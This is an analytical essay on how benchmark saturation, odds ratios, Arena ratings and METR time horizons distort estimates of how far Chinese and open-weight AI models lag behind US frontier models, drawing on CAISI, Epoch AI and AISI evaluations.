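Saturation is common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the best and fifth-best scores on each of 60 language-model benchmarks. On 29 of them, the scores differed by less than about 0.6 standard errors, well within the random variation expected from a limited number of questions. The exact count depends on how test size is treated. To keep a few enormous tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100, and most benchmarks changed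 saturation category when they used the actual question counts. The order from most to least saturated hardly changed, though, and larger tests were less saturated.

### Nine tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to all nine in advance, so it couldn't drop a test after seeing the results.

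Two of the nine benchmarks were held out, meaning that their tasks aren't public and developers are unlikely to have trained on them. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which models have to rewrite a working program in another programming language. The other is the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside companies may have seen.

The table compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation. Most of the scores come from a later report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which gives them to one decimal place. The last column shows GPT-5.5's odds of success divided by DeepSeek's.

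| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 70.5% | 38.5 | 5.1 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 43.8% | 78.0% | 34.2 | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 79% | 33 | 4.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 73.6% | 81.0% | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad-level science) | 73.5% | 79.0% | 5.5 | 1.4 |
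| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.4% | 95.5% | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 95.7% | 98.7% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (same) | 97.1% | 100% | 2.9 | No limit |
| PUMaC 2024 (same) | 96.4% | 96.4% | 0 | 1.0 |

The top three rows show DeepSeek far behind, although someone who saw only the bottom four would conclude that it had almost caught up.

### Odds near the ceiling

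Converting scores to odds partly resolves this contradiction. On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 answers about 76 problems correctly for each one it gets wrong, and DeepSeek about 22. That is a 3.4-fold difference in odds, not far from the 4.5-fold difference on PortBench, although the gap in percentage points is less than a tenth as large on SMT 2025.

Some evidence suggests that odds are a better basis than percentage points for comparing tests. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Gaps between models in log-odds were 0.98 times as large on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU, while gaps in percentage points were about 31% larger. This result is only suggestive, because with six models Costa could have reliably detected only a departure of about 25% or more from a one-to-one relationship.

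But near the ceiling, the odds depend on a few errors. On the 58 problems in SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 missed an average of 0.75 and DeepSeek missed an average of 2.5. Just rounding their scores to 99% and 96% raises the ratio of odds from 3.4 to 4.1.

The standard errors that CAISI reports give a 95% range for the SMT ratio of roughly 1 to 12, so the result is compatible with no difference or a huge one. The range for PortBench is about 2.7 to 7.7. A test with problems as easy as SMT's would need more than 300 of them to match PortBench's precision. The tie on PUMaC is no more informative, since either model could have nearly three times the other's odds. A single error in SMT's answer key would lower a perfect model's score by 1.7 points, more than GPT-5.5 lost in total.

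The wording of the prompt can affect scores more than the difference between the models. For all three mathematics tests in the July report, CAISI used a prompt recommended by the Chinese developer Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

A saturated test can put models in the wrong order. On SMT 2025, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0% and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 97.8%, but on PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%.

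### A gap of 460 points

CAISI also used the Rasch model to place the models on a latent scale, estimating a separate difficulty for each task rather than one for each benchmark. The fit used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. The estimates were 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

On this scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds, so a gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of success on any given task. The ratios in the top rows of the table are only 4 or 5, partly because a benchmark's score is an average over easy and hard tasks.

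Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, and the leader has 14 times the follower's odds of solving each task.

| Tasks | Follower | Leader | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99.6% | 14 |
| Medium | 30% | 86% | 14 |
| Hard | 5% | 42% | 14 |
| Whole test | 43% | 76% | 4.1 |

The overall scores are close to those on PortBench, and the odds ratio calculated from them is only about 4. On easy tasks, the follower already succeeds so often that a 14-fold advantage in odds adds less than 5 points. On hard tasks, the leader still fails more often than it succeeds. The more a test's difficulty varies, the more its average score understates the leader's advantage on individual tasks.

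Averaging probably explains only part of this. The odds ratio on FrontierScience is only 1.4, and averaging could shrink a 14-fold advantage that far only if the test had very few tasks of medium difficulty. DeepSeek may also be better at science than at hacking or abstract puzzles, a difference that a single ability score can't represent.

The size of the gap also depends on CAISI's decision to weight the five domains equally. A scale built only from the mathematics tests would show near parity. The reported margins of error (28 points for each model) imply a ratio between about 11 and 18, but they don't cover choices such as the weighting. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also points out that statisticians developed the standard fitting tools for human tests, while AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and many more questions.

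### Eight months or two?

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. But in the test scores that DeepSeek published with the model, it was roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old.

CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's scores, but DeepSeek itself estimated a larger gap. It wrote in its technical report, in a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, that the model trails the frontier by about three to six months. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, adds that the models DeepSeek named as comparable were about half a year old.

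The two sets of results differ most on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report. A developer tends to publish results on tests where its model does well, and those tests are often saturated. It may also have trained the model on public questions or close copies of them, deliberately or not. These results can't separate the effect of selective reporting from that of training on test questions. But CTF-Archive is public, and DeepSeek did as badly on it as on the two held-out tests, so keeping questions secret can't explain the whole difference.

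Open-weight models generally seem to lag further behind closed models on private tests than on public ones. A 2026 comparison of eight private and nine public benchmarks measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each of a series of score thresholds. The lag was roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

Training on public questions would produce this difference, but so could a hosting error or a difference in the skills tested. Some evaluators reach open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy can score lower than the original. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's model on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score. But the private and public tests covered different skills, and all three benchmarks in the reasoning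 category were private.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent saturation, however. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were about as saturated as public ones, though they studied only four private tests. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to inflate its score, but a model that can do the tasks will still reach the ceiling.

### What does a gap of 3% measure?

News reports often describe the gap between American and Chinese AI as a few per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put it at 2.7% in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464.

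That percentage has no meaning, because the zero point of an Arena rating is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%, but neither change would affect any prediction about votes. The 39-point difference is meaningful because, on the usual scale for such ratings, it implies that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time, excluding ties.

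Arena ratings have no maximum, so the small gap isn't caused by a ceiling on scores, as it can be on a test. The ratings may still understate differences in capability. When two models both answer an everyday question well, the vote can't reflect one model's ability to solve problems the voter didn't ask about. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their models' ratings by adapting them to the site.

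Comparisons with earlier years sometimes mix two scales. The Next Web (2026) compared the 2.7% gap with one of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but the older figures come from tests with a maximum score. The right comparison is with the Arena ratings for that month. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 then had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, so voters would have preferred GPT-4 at least 85% of the time. Measured by Arena votes alone, the gap has still shrunk a great deal.

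The 3% figure that circulated in October 2026 came instead from Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research firm. It reported that the gap between US and Chinese AI had fallen from 15% early in the year to 9% in May, and to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The underlying scores are from LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026).

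LiveBench scores can't exceed 100, so the ceiling may account for some of the narrowing. Suppose the leader had scored 75 when the gap was 15%. If the odds ratio between leader and follower had stayed fixed while the leader rose to 83.4, the gap would have fallen to about 10%. The ceiling alone can't account for a fall to 3%, so Chinese models must have gained ground on LiveBench's tasks. The remaining gap looks larger when measured in points lost, since DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's did.

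CAISI's results show how much such a percentage depends on the mix of tests. GPT-5.5 averaged 86% across all nine, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 72%. Without PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive, the averages are 92% and 88%, a gap of about 4% of the leader's score.

A model can be only a small percentage behind the leader and still be many months behind. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, which followed GLM-5.2's rise to the top of a worldwide ranking in agentic coding (programming with little human help). In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it.

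### How far can CAISI be trusted?

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It also notes that CAISI's index shows a widening gap, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a press release about earlier DeepSeek models, also warned of possible risks to US national security.

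CAISI has a stake in the result, but its test could still be fair. It fixed the benchmark suite in advance, which removed the easiest way to get a desired result, although it also chose the benchmarks. It also published findings that favour DeepSeek. V4 Pro scored slightly above OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini on the latent scale and cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI and Artificial Analysis disagree about whether the gap is growing, but DeepSeek would still be behind if the gap were constant.

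The objection to private tests is harder to answer. PortBench is kept private so that developers can't train on its questions, but this also means outsiders can't inspect the tasks, check the scoring or find out whether the test happens to suit American models. One remedy would be to let an independent group inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. The ARC-AGI-2 result depends less on trust in CAISI, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which wrote the puzzles, isn't part of the US government.

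Public tests provide a partial check. CTF-Archive shows the widest gap in the table, but CAISI gave DeepSeek only some of its challenges and estimated the full score with item response theory. CAISI didn't need to estimate scores this way on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University in which models try to exploit flaws in the software that runs Chrome. In July, CAISI reported ExploitBench scores of 21% for GLM-5.2 and 41% for GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same test and found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was well behind the leaders. An outsider still couldn't repeat the whole comparison, because OpenAI's public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards that were switched off for CAISI's tests.

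## Have followers been closing the gap since 2023?

If returns to compute are logarithmic, the gap in points between leaders and followers on an unbounded scale such as the ECI should stay constant as long as the ratio of their compute does. Each doubling of that ratio should widen the gap by about 3 points, at the average slope Ho and colleagues measured. If capability itself saturates, the gap should shrink even while the ratio grows.

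Saturation should also slow the leader down, but the ECI frontier has advanced faster since 2024. If the gap in ECI points has narrowed, a ceiling on general capability is probably not the reason.

The time lag is harder to interpret because it can shrink while the capability gap stays the same. When the frontier advances faster, it covers the same number of points in less time.

### The measured lags

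Most of the data compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the average lag on the ECI in October 2025 and published an update in May 2026. Mozilla, an advocate of open source, reports the gap on a single day in September in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

Two sources cover only cyber skills, the ability to find and exploit flaws in software and networks: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's study for Epoch AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured individual releases on an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

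| Source | Scale | Open-weight models | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (1.1–5.3) | 7 points (0–14) |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points (7–11) |
| Mozilla | ECI | Best on 1 September 2026 | – | 5 points |
| AISI | Cyber tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | – |
| AISI | Cyber tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4–7 months | – |
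| Barry | Cyber version of the ECI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | – |
| Raschka | Progress Index | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 71 days | – |
| Raschka | Progress Index | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | – |
| Raschka | Progress Index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days | – |
| Raschka | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days | – |
| Raschka | Progress Index | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days | – |

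The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. The first is so wide that the gap could have grown or shrunk by several points between the two Epoch AI estimates. The September figure of 5 points describes a single day, a few weeks after a major open-weight release, so it may not reflect a lasting narrowing.

Raschka measured each model's lag on the day its weights became public, counting back to the first day a public closed model had matched its score. Followers' lags are shortest on release day, because they grow by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The release-day lags show no clear trend.

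In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, which would reach zero on 3 December 2026. But on that day, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on a related index. Dborin had doubted the forecast from the start because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks was almost flat at just under five months.

The best evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from Mozilla's analysis of METR's data on task length. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, a lag of about 4.4 months. It also finds that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, so the difference between the two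 rates needs confirmation.

AISI's cyber figures show a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best American models from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

The midpoint of AISI's range fell from 8 months to 5.5, but the gap in capability would be unchanged if closed models were improving about 45% faster by 2026. AISI saw rapid progress in closed models up to February 2026, and two stronger ones, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, followed in April. Barry's later figure is higher, at 6–7 months, but it uses a different scale.

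### Cycles

The gap has varied widely around these averages. In July 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap reopened in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In its account, each era begins when a leading developer makes an advance and jumps ahead, and others then work out what it did and close the gap. By its measurements, the time open models take to match an era's first closed model has halved with each new era.

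That is evidence that methods spread faster than they used to. But the first model of an era is a fixed target, which a follower always reaches eventually through the access effect, and by then the leader may have released several better models. Cloutier and colleagues also used a different set of benchmarks for each era, so their results can't show whether the gap has changed on one continuous scale.

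### Why are 8 points only four months?

Epoch AI's four-month figure is well short of the seven months the frontier would take to gain 8 points at its average pace. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that a follower has caught up. An unusually fast frontier isn't the main reason, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 eight and a half months after GPT-5, and the two are about 8 points apart.

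For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test for significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and refitted the whole index to each sample. If the open model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch AI counted the open model as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

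Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, illustrates the difference. It scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored in November 2025. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least six months behind in late May. But the uncertainty intervals for both scores are more than 10 points wide, so Kimi K2.6 probably scores higher in enough refits to count as level with Gemini 3 Pro. Its lag is then shorter because it starts from a later, stronger closed model.

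The remaining month probably comes from the frontier's uneven rise. The leaders' score jumps when they release a new model, so if a follower's score falls within a jump, its lag is counted from that release. A line rising steadily by 14 points a year would have passed the follower's score earlier, giving a longer lag.

The gap in points doesn't depend on any of these choices, because Epoch AI just subtracted one score from the other each day. So it is the better figure for testing the predictions that follow from the two kinds of returns.

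### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. Artificial Analysis ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind only the newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot also said K3 trailed those two. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

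A week after Kimi K3 was announced, UK AISI and CAISI published the results of their joint test of its cyber skills. The table combines these results with the more exact scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks solved at the most severe level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
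| Steps completed in a simulated network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

On ExploitBench, the leading American models had almost seven times Kimi K3's odds of success. Kimi K3 may have nearly caught up in general and been weak mainly in offensive hacking. The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot trained it largely on outputs from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so those outputs would contain few examples of it. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable.

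Alternatively, Kimi K3 may have been further behind in general than its rankings implied, and a hard test exposed this. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi reports a preliminary, unofficial ECI score between those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. That would put it about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. thezvi also notes that Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort, which usually meant using far more text than the American models in similar tests.

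Results outside cybersecurity give the second reading some support. By Mozilla's figures, Kimi K3 came first in a public vote on website code and nearly tied GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks in a computer terminal (88.3 against 88.8). But Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on professional knowledge work, and cyber filters can't explain that lead. If those points work like Arena's, graders would prefer Fable 5 about 63% of the time.

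GLM-5.2 also counts against the filter explanation. CAISI found that it matched an American model from December 2025 overall and a newer one, from February 2026, in cyber skills. If filters generally kept followers from learning these skills, GLM-5.2 should have done worse in cyber than overall. But Z.ai may have relied less on a leader's outputs than Moonshot did, so this doesn't rule out the explanation for Kimi K3.

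Both readings can be partly right, and the gap of 44 percentage points looks smaller when measured in months. In CAISI's report two weeks earlier, GPT-5.5 had scored 41% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview 57%. GPT-5.5 was less than three months old when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so American scores had risen very quickly. Kimi K3 also trailed GPT-5.5 by 9 points, though the two reports may have used slightly different settings, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other.

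The joint assessment was also small, because the way Moonshot hosted the model let the testers run only selected evaluations. They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The American models again ran without their system-level safeguards, so ordinary users couldn't have got the 76% result from the public versions.

### What was the compute ratio?

Open-weight developers aren't always followers in compute. The next table applies the average slope of 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute to three pairs of models. The scores and most of the compute figures come from the data behind Epoch AI's two ECI estimates. The compute figure for o1 is a guess from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

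| Open-weight model | Closed model | Closed model's compute divided by open model's | Predicted gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | GPT-4 | 26 | 13 points | 13 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | −1 point | 2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | o1 | 12 | 10 points | 8 points |

When the gap closed in 2024, Meta, the open-weight developer, had used about as much compute as Anthropic, or more. The gap reopened once the best open models came from Chinese developers, who had roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. Logarithmic returns to compute predict both changes without any capability ceiling.

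The match is closer than the data justify, because each score could be off by several points, closed developers rarely publish their compute, and there are only three pairs. Money also doesn't guarantee a small gap. Amazon can afford far more compute than Moonshot, yet its Ergo came out 175 days behind.

Followers have also done better lately than compute alone would suggest. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, less than 2 points below GPT-5, which was under six months old. By Epoch AI's estimates, it used an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, Kimi K2.5 should have been about 6 points behind. The 4-point difference between the expected and actual gaps is within the scores' margin of error, but if real, it corresponds to about a threefold gain in efficiency.

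### Copying and distillation

Epoch AI considers three ways that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could make up the difference. The follower could invent better methods, copy the leader's methods or train on the leader's outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

Epoch AI doubts that followers out-invent leaders. DeepSeek has produced important efficiency improvements, and a shortage of compute gives developers a reason to try risky ideas. But testing ideas takes compute too, and most of the computing budget at AI companies goes to experiments. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

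Followers clearly copy leaders' methods. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. A small academic team got fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with only high-level information about its design. But a follower still has to experiment and then run its own training, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

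Training on a leader's outputs, loosely called distillation, helps followers most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have gathered around 100 billion tokens this way. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil its R1 model into smaller ones. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold.

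Distilled models look closest to the original on tests where the best scores are near the maximum. On MATH, DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3%, and a distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9%. On the harder AIME competition, the scores were 79.8% and 28.9%.

Distillation also makes it harder to infer the returns to compute. A follower that learns from the leader's newest model trails by the time it takes to collect the outputs and train on them. If that takes about four months, the lag stays near four months, whether returns are logarithmic or saturating. But the compute ratio still matters, because the follower needs enough compute to train a model that can learn the leader's skills.

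### Models the leaders keep back

The measurements cover only models that outsiders can test, and leaders sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower matches it four months after release, the measured lag is four months but the actual lag is seven. Longer delays before release would therefore make followers appear to catch up even if nothing else changed. Holding a model back also stops followers from training on its outputs, so the measured lag could shrink at first and grow later.

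Epoch AI says its figures may understate the true gap because they leave out unreleased models and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Neither undermines the claim that the gap is steady if the understatement stays about the same over time, but nobody outside the leading companies can check that for unreleased models.

### A coming test

The gap has been roughly steady since late 2024, which gives little support to the idea that general capability is saturating. But logarithmic returns and distillation could each produce a steady gap, and telling them apart would require a large change in the compute ratio between leaders and followers. A new American rule may cause such a change.

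Until recently, Chinese developers could rent time on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Epoch AI warned in April that American data-centre construction and export controls could widen the ratio, though smuggling and China's own chips could offset some of the increase.

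A larger ratio of leaders' compute to followers' compute should widen the gap in ECI points if returns are logarithmic, but not if general capability is saturating. If distillation determines how fast followers progress, their lag should stay near its present length as long as they can get the leaders' outputs and have enough compute to learn from them.

*The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If the interval doubled from six months to twelve, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. Its lag behind the leader, averaged over every day, would then grow by about three months, even if each new model were as close to the leader at release as before. Measuring the gap in ECI points on release day avoids this problem.

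The rule's effects will take time to show, because much of the training for open-weight models released in early 2027 will have happened before it came into force. If the leaders also crack down on distillation in the same months, either change could explain a wider gap. The two should still affect developers differently, since a company that rents few foreign chips but relies heavily on a leader's outputs would lose little from the rule and a lot from the crackdown.

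## Which kinds of work may have no ceiling?

On a four-minute task, a model can't do better than succeed every time. But some work takes people weeks or years, and there are problems no one has been able to solve. If better models keep completing longer tasks and solving harder problems, a leader could stay ahead on those even after followers have caught up on everything short and easy.

### METR's time horizon

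METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to do it. To measure an AI agent, METR has it attempt each task six times, then fits a logistic curve to success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon is given in human working time, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000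 times, rather than as one 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could divide the problems among themselves.

Time horizon has no maximum, but the length of the available test tasks limits how much of it can be measured. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, then grew faster. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The 95% interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

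In a November update, METR added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

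The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% after fixing a modelling mistake.

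### From step accuracy to task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain how horizons can keep growing while scores on short tests level off. If a task has n independent steps that all have to go right, a model with accuracy p per step succeeds with probability p^n, as before. Setting this equal to a target success rate q and solving for n gives

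n = log q / log p ≈ −log q / ε,

where ε = 1 − p is the error rate per step. The approximation holds when errors are rare.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it finish tasks ten times as long. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise its score by less than one percentage point.

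Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to look up a series of words and add their numbers. At a success rate of about 80%, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If the steps were independent, the models' accuracies per step would be 99.99% and 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for the fivefold difference in the number of steps.

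### How does the horizon respond to compute?

If the error rate per step falls as a power of compute, the formula implies that the horizon rises as a power of compute. A leader with ten times the follower's compute then has a horizon longer by a constant factor, and the gap in hours grows as both improve.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the same kind of curve in a different way. They assume that algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of compute spent on experiments. Under that assumption, the steady growth rates of horizon and compute from 2019 to 2025 imply that the horizon is a power of effective compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

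They checked the curve on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method and differ mainly in compute. On a plot of log horizon against log compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, over about four orders of magnitude. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. Adjusting for this ratio raised the variation explained to 95%. The changing ratio could also partly explain why these models' ECI scores seem to flatten.

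This is useful support, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the slope. They put algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, and training compute grew about fourfold a year, so effective compute grew about 14-fold a year while the horizon grew 3.3-fold. At that rate, ten times the effective compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. The training-loss exponent of 0.155 would multiply it by only 1.4, so errors on METR's tasks have fallen much faster than training loss.

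The recent acceleration fits their model poorly. The growth rate of horizons on a log scale has nearly doubled, but Epoch AI found no matching change in the growth of training compute around 2024. New training methods seem to have changed the horizon that a given amount of compute produces. The assumption that experimental compute sets the pace of algorithmic progress also leaves out research done by AI systems. METR reported in November that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

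Whitfill and colleagues forecast that a one-month horizon would arrive in 2033 if OpenAI's compute grew as the company then planned, and in 2029 if compute growth followed its past trend. Going from a horizon of one working week to one working month takes two doublings, or about seven months at the current pace. Their prediction about a slowdown is still untested, because OpenAI planned for compute growth to slow only from about 2028.

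### One trend, two measures

Fogelson and colleagues plot the consequences for the same leader and flat-budget follower as in their earlier example, with the leader's horizon doubling every seven months. Their published code gives these values:

| Start of | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Gap in horizon | Gap in success on four-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50 minutes | 19 minutes | 31 minutes | 10 points |
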